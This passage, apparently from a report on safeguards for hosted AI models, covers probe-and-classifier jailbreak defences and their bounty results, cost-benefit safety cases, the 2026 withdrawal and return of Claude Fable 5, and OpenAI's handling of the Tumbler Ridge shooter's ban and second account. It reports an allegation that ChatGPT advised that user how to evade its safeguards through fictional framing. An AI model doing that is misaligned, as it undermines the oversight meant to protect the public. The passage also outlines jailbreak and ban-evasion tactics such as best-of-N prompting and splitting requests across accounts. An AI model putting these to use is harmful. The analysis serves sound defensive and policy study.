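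The check that takes the least computation is a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of numbers that the model computes internally as it writes. The model produces these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no work. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues put the probe's added computation at about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

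A harmful answer and a harmless one can begin with the same words, so ordinary training would teach the probe to score that shared opening as fifty-fifty. During training, the researchers gave more weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so it could score the opening as harmless until something harmful followed. They also averaged its score over 16 tokens so one alarming word wouldn't stop an answer.

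In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The system then combines the two scores, which works better than using either alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

### What the gate stops and what it costs

To test these designs, Cunningham and colleagues paid people to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They recorded a high-risk vulnerability if a single attack got answers to more than five of the questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

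| Design | Computing cost, relative to the oldest design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

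In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final design, nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions. The improvement over the oldest design is plausible, but the evidence is only a few events. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have revealed three or four vulnerabilities instead of one. Some attackers are also stronger than bounty hunters. Experts outside the bounty programme found *universal jailbreaks*, which work on most questions in a field, for the design in the third row, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

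The best figure for the percentage of attacks blocked is still from 2025. In an automated test about chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues found that a guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model unguarded. This percentage depends heavily on which attacks are in the test, and a persistent attacker needs only one successful attack.

Wrongful refusals are rare by these measures. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the final design flagged 0.05% of queries, including those it was right to flag. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but they themselves measured the older design at 0.073%, so the new design explains little of the drop.

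The saving in computing is much larger. Sharma and colleagues reported that their gate added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. If the final design needs 3.5% as much computing as that gate, it adds a little under 1%, but this estimate is rough because the two gates guarded different models.

Fable's gate interrupts people far more often. At launch, Anthropic said the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many queries, so this figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05%, but most of the difference is probably deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked because it would otherwise have had to hold back the whole model for weeks or months.

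Narrowing what the classifier catches is hard because beneficial and harmful work can look alike. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic pictures requests on a scale from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with dual-use research near the harmful end, and sets the classifier's boundary partway into the harmless side as a safety margin. In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution, retrained the classifier and moved the boundary. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Questions about lab results and symptoms now mostly get through, but virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback, so Fable remains unusable for professional drug development.

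The cyber gate also has side effects. paddo reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cyber safeguards interrupted tasks unrelated to hacking. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores of 74.6% for the newer Fable and 75.3% for the newer Mythos on a related test of scientific work.

As for attacks on Fable itself, an outside bounty programme had produced no universal jailbreak after more than 1,000 hours when Anthropic launched the model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had made progress towards one in a brief test. One outside partner tried single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable complied with none. (A classifier that Anthropic added after suspending both models in June blocks the technique behind the suspension "in over 99% of cases",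 as Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports.)

### Out of the user's reach

These safeguards work only on a server that the user can't alter. Someone running a model on their own machine can leave out a guard model published with open weights. They could also switch off the linear probe without harming the model, even though the probe reads the model's own internal numbers.

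Running the classifier on the host's servers also forces attackers to practise where the host can see them. In the bounty programmes, each serious finding took tens of thousands of attempts or more, and the host can record every attempt made on its servers. An attacker with their own copy of the classifier could test variations in private and send the host only the one that worked.

Still, a gate of this kind checks one exchange at a time. PromptLock's requests were small programming jobs, and any one of them would have given a classifier little reason to block it. An exchange classifier can catch pieces that come back together within a conversation, but not pieces that someone requests in separate conversations or from separate accounts and assembles elsewhere.

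Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives another example, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets through. Each variation on its own looks like a single odd request. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also be visible only across many requests, so Anthropic keeps Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days by default.

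A developer can also make the gate strict enough to block the innocent-looking pieces, but this most affects people who have good reasons to ask for them, such as biologists and security professionals.

### Who gets Mythos

Anthropic checks who these people are and then relaxes the safeguards for them. Mythos 5 went first to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Life scientists can now apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program. For security work, the Cyber Verification Program has offered three levels of access since October 2026, covering recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

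| Level | Work it permits | Who can apply | Most users per organisation | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming and ranking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, writing attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
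| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details and describe their security work. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs outside evidence, such as an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without these can instead offer a company registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a redacted report or reference from a recent client. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access.

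Applicants also have to attest to their security measures, which include replacing API keys at least every seven days and, above the lowest level, running background checks on staff. These rules are presumably meant to keep a criminal who can't pass the vetting from stealing the login of someone who has passed it.

Approved users still face restrictions. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data at every level, and it warns approved users that the classifiers may block some permitted work. It can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. Most participants give up some privacy when they prove who they are, and more when they use the model, because they have to accept data retention.

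The programme also restricts resale, which addresses the problem seen with the study-help app, where the host can't tell who is using another firm's product. A security firm with separate approval may use Claude on a client's behalf, provided the client never prompts the model or sees its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept products in which customers can write their own prompts. Similarly, its own Claude Security uses Mythos to scan a company's code for flaws and suggest repairs for people to review. Every Claude Enterprise customer can use it without access to Mythos itself.

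Vetting shows who somebody is and what their employer does. It can't show what they will do next month.

### From hours of effort to expected harm

Anthropic concedes that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. Whether that is enough depends on how long attackers keep trying and what they can do once they succeed.

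*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to quantify this. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated threshold. The paper's example concerns an imaginary developer whose model could help a *novice*, someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, cause large-scale harm. The developer argues that the model adds risk only by helping novices along one particular route, that its tests, if anything, overstate this risk, and that the safeguards will stay in place.

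Experts first write a set of requests that a novice on this route would need answered. A *red team*, people the developer pays to attack its safeguards, then tries to get the answers. The developer records the time each member spends per fulfilled request. Members should be better than real novices at getting past the safeguards, earn more when they succeed and own no shares in the company.

Bans would constantly interrupt this test, so the developer measures the delay they cause separately. Red team members in the main test keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when they would have lost one and adds time to their score. To determine how much time to add, a second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account despite identity checks.

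The next step turns time into risk. The *uplift*, U, is the extra harm expected because the model is available:

U = R(post) − R(none)

R(post) is the expected yearly harm with the safeguarded model on the market, and R(none) is the harm without any model. Each is calculated in the same way:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D the damage per success. The function f(t) describes how long people persist before they give up, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting t days succeeds. Only p changes between the two cases. (The paper's second equation, for R(none), contains a misprint. It shows the success curve for the model without safeguards where the curve for no AI belongs.)

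The safeguards enter through the rule that time spent evading them shifts the success curve:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Someone who sends Q requests a day to a model without safeguards needs r/Q days to make r requests. Safeguards add E(r) days, so the person's chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days is the same as it would have been after r/Q days without them.

### An invented example

Suppose people make ten attempts a year to cause some harm. An attempt has a 5% chance of success if it lasts long enough and no chance otherwise. The lengths of attempts follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days, so the share that last at least t days is e^(−t/60). We set D to 1, so R counts successes.

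Without AI, the person needs 180 days to succeed. With an ungated model they need 30, because the task takes 300 answers and they can use ten a day. A gate adds 60 days, which they spend looking for ways past it. The host also bans them six times, and each ban delays them by five days, adding another 30.

| Situation | Days needed | Share of attempts that last long enough | Expected successes a year |
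|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 180 | 5.0% | 0.025 |
| Ungated model | 30 | 60.7% | 0.303 |
| Gated model | 90 | 22.3% | 0.112 |
| Gated model with bans | 120 | 13.5% | 0.068 |

The ungated model raises the expected rate from about one success in 40 years to one in just over three. The gate lowers that to one in nine years, and adding bans lowers it to one in 15. The uplift is 0.278 successes a year for the ungated model, 0.087 with the gate, and 0.043 with the gate and bans. If the developer's threshold were 0.05, it could release the model with both safeguards but not with the gate alone. The misprinted equation would subtract 0.303 instead of 0.025, giving an uplift of −0.235 for the model with both safeguards and wrongly implying that its release makes the world safer.

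The 60 days are invented, and real figures are hard to interpret. The one high-risk attack on Anthropic's final design took its discoverer 30 hours, less than a working week. But the testers together spent 1,736 hours, or about 217 eight-hour days, to get that one success. A lucky or talented attacker might need about 30 hours, and a typical one may never succeed.

Suppose somebody posts a copy of an equally capable open-weight model with its safeguards removed. People who download it spend no time on evasion, so E(r) is zero, success takes 30 days again, and the expected rate returns to about 0.303 a year. The gate on the closed model still works, but attackers have no reason to try to get past it. Clymer and colleagues argue in part that nobody outside the developer is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards, which is false for a model with public weights from the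 day it is released.

The open copy also raises R(none) for the next closed model to 0.303, because people can now reach that level without that model. A gated model of equal ability therefore adds no uplift. OpenAI applied this marginal-risk reasoning to gpt-oss-120b.

### Is time the only barrier?

Clymer and colleagues list the assumptions behind their model and admit that some are false. They call it a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but argue that developers can choose inputs pessimistic enough to make up for the errors.

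The most doubtful assumption is that AI affects risk only by saving time. A good model might also help a novice succeed at something they would have got wrong however long they worked. Suppose it raises the chance of success from 5% to 10% for attempts that last long enough. A gate that only delays people would not lower that chance for those who get through. With a gate and bans, the model would then lead to 0.135 successes a year instead of 0.068, and its uplift would rise from 0.043 to 0.110, well over the threshold.

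Anthropic's own tests suggest that a model can help people produce plans much faster even when the plans probably wouldn't work. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which participants used Mythos 5.2 for 16 hours, some of them on a task about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, a roughly sevenfold saving that is close to the sixfold saving in the example. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

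The model also leaves out deterrence. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer reports the worst cases to the police, which may discourage people who would otherwise have spent another month on jailbreaks. In this respect, the calculation probably overstates the risk.

An attacker's patience matters as much as their ability. If attempts lasted 180 days on average instead of 60, there would be 0.423 successes a year with the ungated model and 0.257 with the model that has a gate and bans. The safeguards would prevent about 39% of successes, compared with 78% in the original example. The argument doesn't apply to a government laboratory, because it is even more patient and has far more money than a novice. But Anthropic said it made Fable's biology gate so broad partly because it was concerned about well-resourced attackers, and the novice calculation doesn't show that the gate would delay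 them for long.

The calculation treats the number of attempts as fixed, but an easier route may tempt more people, and expected harm rises in proportion to the number of attempts. It also assumes that attackers send the gated model the same requests they would send an ungated one, which a sensible attacker wouldn't do. If 200 of the 300 requests looked innocent enough to pass, and the remaining 100 took a third as long to sneak through as all 300 would have, the gate would add 20 days instead of 60. Expected successes with the gate alone would then be 0.217 a year, nearly double the original 0.112.

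People also share jailbreaks, which violates the model's assumption that attempts are independent. A developer can respond to a shared jailbreak, but not to an open model that has been stripped of its safeguards. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that retrains its classifiers every day on newly discovered attacks, and they allow it a month to get the risk back under control. In their simulation, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough.

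In the example, someone halfway through the 120-day route has 150 requests left, if the delays fall evenly, and can finish them in 15 days with a working jailbreak. Someone who starts on the day the jailbreak appears can finish in 30 days. A developer that used its whole month would be too late to stop either of them.

Even those 15 and 30 days depend on the limit of ten useful requests a day. Somebody growing an organism has to wait for it to grow between questions, but an agent breaking into a network can send 300 requests in an afternoon. Clymer and colleagues say that their approach is hard to justify for harms that need few requests, and they leave fast-moving harms as an open problem. The argument probably suits biological weapons fairly well, but many cyberattacks move too fast for it. In those cases, the developer may have only hours to notice a jailbreak and repair the gate or, if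 it can't, restrict access to the model.

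## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, withdrew it that Friday night, and brought it back on 1 July. The US government had ordered the company to keep the model away from foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals, so it cut off every customer.

### From launch to shutdown

Officials knew about the launch beforehand. Freifeld, reporting for Reuters, cites a person close to Anthropic who said the company had tested Fable with the government and received its approval to deploy. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a similar source says only that Anthropic gave notice several times and the government didn't object.

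On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a host of its models, told the administration that it had found a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable into identifying a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one.

People disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic later reported that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks,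 a former White House adviser on AI, who took the opposite view. He described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model.

Accounts of the notice period conflict too. An official told Axios the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. A source in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) added that nobody had mentioned such a threat before, which is hard to reconcile with the official's account.

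Fable was still running when the 90 minutes ended. Anthropic received the formal order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick said he was worried that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. The order took effect immediately, and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

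Anthropic needed help from the other companies that hosted Claude Fable 5 to withdraw it. AWS said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout.

### Why an order about foreigners reached everyone

The order did not bar US citizens in the United States from using Fable. But US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a *deemed export*. The order therefore covered a French student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

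A host can estimate where a request comes from by its internet address. Anthropic was already keeping its models from foreign adversaries, according to Axios, so it could probably have blocked most users abroad that evening. This wouldn't have blocked the student in Boston, who may have an American address, phone number and bank card. An account normally contains nothing that reveals citizenship. Anthropic explained that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

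Anthropic had some means of checking identity. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* reports that the company added a clause to its privacy policy earlier that month, under which users may have to upload a driving licence or passport "in certain circumstances". But a driving licence generally doesn't prove citizenship, and collecting passports from every chatbot user would take a long time and create a very sensitive database.

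Business customers make the problem harder, because a firm like the one behind the study-help app would have to check its own users, and large employers would similarly have to check their staff. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* suggests that global law firms might have to base lawyers' access to each tool on citizenship instead of role.

So Anthropic's "could not" seems fair for Fable on that Friday night. It is less clearly fair for Mythos 5, which only a few partners had. Given a few days, Anthropic could probably have asked those partners which of their staff were US citizens. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes in passing that shutting the models down may also have served a political purpose.

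On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign staff use it. Anthropic could enforce this selective restriction because it already manages access by organisation and did not need to check anyone's nationality.

### How Fable came back

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if the company failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed.

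Anthropic had also added the new classifier mentioned earlier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report over 99% of the time. That figure does not measure how well the classifier handles other jailbreaks, and by Anthropic's own account the blocked technique only gave access to routine defensive work. The classifier also hinders ordinary programmers by flagging harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

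Anthropic promised that Fable would be available on its own platforms, including the Claude app and Claude Code, from 1 July, and said AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry would follow as quickly as possible. In practice the delay was short. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) records a successful request through AWS at 15:50 Japan time on 1 July, when it was still 30 June in San Francisco, though some other AWS routes were returning errors.

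### Five kinds of correction

Total shutdown is the bluntest of the measures that O'Brien and colleagues call deployment corrections. They sort these corrections into five categories, which have different architectural requirements.

| Correction | Examples | What the host or developer needs | In the Fable episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| User restrictions | Blocking some users, or admitting only approved ones | Accounts that record the trait it is sorting by | The order of 12 June (by nationality) and the exemption of 26 June (by organisation) |
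| Frequency limits | Caps on prompts, tool calls, users or applications | A server that counts requests | No such safety measure announced |
| Capability restrictions | Filtering outputs, shortening the text a model can take in, ending customers' fine-tuning | Control of the model or the software around it | The new classifier |
| Use restrictions | Banning high-stakes applications, limiting tools | Knowledge of what customers are doing, and terms to enforce | Mythos 5 reserved for defensive security work |
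| Shutdown | Removing a model from the market, cutting the power, destroying the files | Control of every server with the weights, or help from whoever has it | 12 June to 1 July |

Shutting a model down requires less information than any other safeguard, because the host doesn't need to know who the users are or what they want. So a company can do it in an evening, even when it can't carry out a less drastic measure.

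A frequency limit would have been almost as easy, but it works best against harms that require volume, such as mass-produced propaganda. Someone looking for a flaw in one program may need only a few requests. A use restriction has the problem Moussouris described, since an attacker and a defender can ask the same question about the same code.

The government was concerned about what the model could do, so a capability restriction was the closest fit. Anthropic could have sent every request involving security flaws to Opus 4.8 while it worked on the classifier, much as it had launched Fable with nearly all biology blocked. That might have addressed the concern, but it wouldn't have satisfied the order. Export controls regulate who receives something, so the government restricted users instead, and it sorted them by a criterion for which Anthropic had no data.

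In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues described a hypothetical total shutdown, for different reasons than the withdrawal of Fable 5. In their scenario, attackers use a leaked model to write jailbreaks for a stronger one faster than its developer can block them. The developer considers keeping the stronger model available to pre-approved customers, but decides against it because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. Unlike Anthropic, this developer already had a list of approved customers. The researchers recommend preparing incident responses in advance, and building a list of verified customers takes much longer than the time Anthropic had.

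### What customers lost

AWS's customers had reason to expect a more gradual withdrawal. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* gives June 2027 as the model's earliest retirement date, with a legacy period of at least six months. Dates like these help customers plan for ordinary retirement but don't protect them against a government order.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. The company is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. Its complaint, quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". This is strong language about a model that had been on sale for three days, especially as Anthropic's older models still worked. Legion argued that AI advances so quickly that a company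 can't catch up after a suspension.

O'Brien and colleagues had expected dependence on a model to grow over time. They cited two chatbots that were withdrawn before many other products relied on them: Microsoft's Tay, after 16 hours, and Meta's Galactica, after three days. Fable was also available for three days, but Anthropic described it as already "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". A company that adds a new model to products people already use can reach all those people at once, though three days is hardly long enough for most of them to come to rely on it.

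The shutdown also cut off people who were trying to make the model safer, including the UK's AI Security Institute, which was evaluating both models at the time. Freifeld reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

Customers can reduce this risk by keeping a second model ready, preferably from another developer. O'Brien and colleagues propose that developers arrange such fallbacks with their customers beforehand. A fallback keeps a product running, but it may perform worse, and the company has to test its product on both models. Running a downloaded open-weight model removes the risk of a remote cut-off.

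### Why keep the ability to withdraw a model

Testing before release doesn't find every problem. Anthropic, the US government, the UK institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and Amazon still found a new technique within days. That technique may have been minor, but O'Brien and colleagues argue that the next discovery might not be, because people find new uses for a model after release and other researchers find ways to make it more capable.

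A central host can also undo a withdrawal. Fable's customers lost access for less than three weeks, and the reported weakness was mostly fixed when it returned. If a developer mistakenly publishes the weights of a dangerous model, it can't take them back. A few mistaken shutdowns are probably worth accepting for a model that might do very serious harm.

How much a shutdown protects anyone depends on what other models are available. If Anthropic's tests were right, a person who wanted those vulnerabilities could have got them from several other models on the night Fable was shut down. An administration official told Axios that other models didn't worry the government because they were less capable than Mythos. That would justify the shutdown if the jailbreak gave access to what only Mythos could do, but Anthropic says it didn't.

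Developers and governments had no agreed way to settle such a disagreement. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first criterion and fairly high on the last, because Anthropic says the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws. People who weigh these criteria differently could still disagree about whether to withdraw a model.

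### Who controls the switch

If a developer can withdraw a model from everyone, others can force it to do so. In this case, a single letter to the company was enough, although the letter's legal authority was doubtful.

As Rozenshtein points out, Fable's weights never left the servers, so a control on exporting them wouldn't have affected ordinary users. The government had to treat *access* to the model as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had advised that access to cloud software was not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access.

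Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's possible defence that access gives away the technology itself, because it makes distillation possible. But the deemed-export rule exempts software in the form that computers run, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. According to the essay, it is hard to see why the rule should treat the laborious copying of a model more strictly. Legion's lawsuit might have settled the question, but the company dropped it after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

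Anthropic didn't dispute that governments should be able to block a dangerous model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power in an essay that same month. The company objected to the process, which it said should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also argued that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so recalling models over them would halt almost every new release.

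The complaint about process is persuasive even if the jailbreak was serious. Anthropic says the letter didn't give specific details of the security concern, and a developer can't fix a flaw that nobody has described to it. The complaint is weaker if officials did spend Friday morning explaining the problem, as they claim. There was also reason to worry about favouritism. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year in a dispute over military uses of its models, and Rozenshtein quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrating the new order as vindication.

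Four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asked what evidence the department had, whether it had tested other models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the model back. One of the four, Ted Lieu, has also co-introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to build a way to shut down their systems. The two positions are compatible, since someone can want every powerful model to have a kill switch and still want rules about who may use it.

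At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and hadn't needed to. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the body that assesses such risks. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested the safeguards Fable had before and after the shutdown and agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong.

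Kessler also told lawmakers that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the administration's voluntary process for new models. By then, OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers took the episode as a reason to call for AI that Washington couldn't switch off. In August the administration reportedly finished the framework for its voluntary process but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Developers preparing a launch therefore couldn't check what might prompt another letter.

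## A banned ChatGPT account and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

An account ban is supposed to cut off one person, whereas withdrawing Fable 5 cut off every customer. A ban should work best in a hosted app, where the company that runs the model also controls the login page. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user for breaking its rules on violence, but she set up a second account, which OpenAI didn't notice. On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, and then herself. Two of the victims died at her home and six at the local secondary school.

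### What OpenAI knew

*OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the ban about ten days after the shooting. Canada's AI minister then summoned the company's leaders to Ottawa, and O'Leary (2026), its vice-president of global policy, followed up with a letter. She wrote that an automated system had flagged the account, and that human reviewers had considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the user but did not refer her to the police, because they had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

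Accounts differ on how OpenAI reached that decision. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated the case and decided against a referral. The people suing OpenAI claim that two employees who reviewed the account believed the user posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). British Columbia's government alleges that OpenAI's leadership refused this advice. No court has tested either allegation.

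OpenAI found the second account only after the shooter's name became public, and then gave it to the police.

How ChatGPT responded to her is disputed too. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT advised her on getting around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT turned down over 1,800 of her prompts and suggested over 500 times that she get professional help, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Both could be true, since she exchanged thousands of messages with it. A host can also count refusals, so if many of them came after the ban, her second account was producing the kind of signal that usage monitoring is meant to catch.

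### From a flag to a police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company enforces its rules in ChatGPT. Automated systems look for signs of misuse in what users write and how they behave. The systems include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and *hash matching*, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Some signs appear only over a long conversation or across several. People can also report content to OpenAI.

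Trained staff then read the flagged conversation in context. They can dismiss the flag, ask for a more detailed review or decide that the user has broken the rules. Anthropic can warn users, suspend them or ban them permanently. OpenAI says it aims to revoke access immediately for a bannable offence, and that it may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.

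Staff investigate a small number of cases more deeply, assessing the risk against structured criteria and consulting mental health and behavioural experts about difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

A ban and a police referral require different evidence. A reviewer can decide whether a conversation broke a rule by reading it. Deciding whether to refer the user to the police requires predicting what that person will do offline, usually without knowing whether they own a gun or have threatened anyone before. The police may be able to find that out, but only if they know which person to check.

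Clymer and colleagues counted bans as delays for someone who needs hundreds of answers from a model. Someone planning a shooting may not need the model at all, so a ban may not delay them, and it can keep the company from seeing what they are thinking about.

OpenAI has added some options between telling nobody and calling the police. Since autumn 2025, parents have been able to link their account to their teenager's. They can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may notify them if its system and reviewers detect acute distress. In April 2026, the company said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact. Both features work only if somebody sets them up beforehand, and a user who wants to hide can open an account without them.

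### Recognising someone who comes back

To keep a banned person out, a host has to work out which new accounts belong to them. It can compare email addresses, phone numbers, payment cards, IP addresses, cookies and device details across accounts, or look for the same writing style and unusual interests.

Most of these signals are easy to change. A new email address costs nothing, and a free account doesn't require a card. A borrowed computer breaks the link to the old device, and a virtual private network hides the user's internet address. The host could act on weaker matches, but it would ban more of the wrong people, because families share computers and a whole school may reach the internet through one address.

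O'Leary doesn't explain in the letter why OpenAI's detection system missed the second account. The company found that account once the shooter's name was public, so something in its records probably already tied it to her. But an automatic check on names would also block everyone who shares a name with a banned user.

People can also return because the company lets them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a separate California case in which a woman says OpenAI had deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. Freiberger's *A Judge Cut One Man Off From ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI reversed the suspension. The woman's court application, *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), asked a judge to make OpenAI cut the man off and ensure that he had not created new accounts. The judge granted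 a temporary restraining order barring him from ChatGPT. OpenAI can disable a known account in minutes, but it can't easily be certain that he has no others.

The most effective fix would be to verify every user's identity. Anthropic has started asking for identity verification in "a few use cases", according to Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026). If a chatbot required a passport from everyone, a banned person could not sign up again under their own name. But the check would have to come before the ban, or the host would have no verified identity to block.

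This would require hundreds of millions of people to identify themselves so that a company could exclude a much smaller number. Some people, including many teenagers, don't have the necessary documents. The company could also connect people's legal names to what they had typed about their illnesses and marriages, and a thief or a court might obtain both. Many people would probably refuse. British Columbia's privacy commissioner, Harvey (2026), in *Speech to 3rd Annual Vancouver International Security Summit*, cites a survey in which 78% of respondents had at some point refused to give an organisation their personal information.

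Identity checks wouldn't stop a banned person from borrowing a relative's account, switching to another company's chatbot or downloading an open-weight model. A host could ask for identity documents only when a new account resembles a banned one. This would bother far fewer people, but the host would still choose them using the same weak signals.

### Millions of bans

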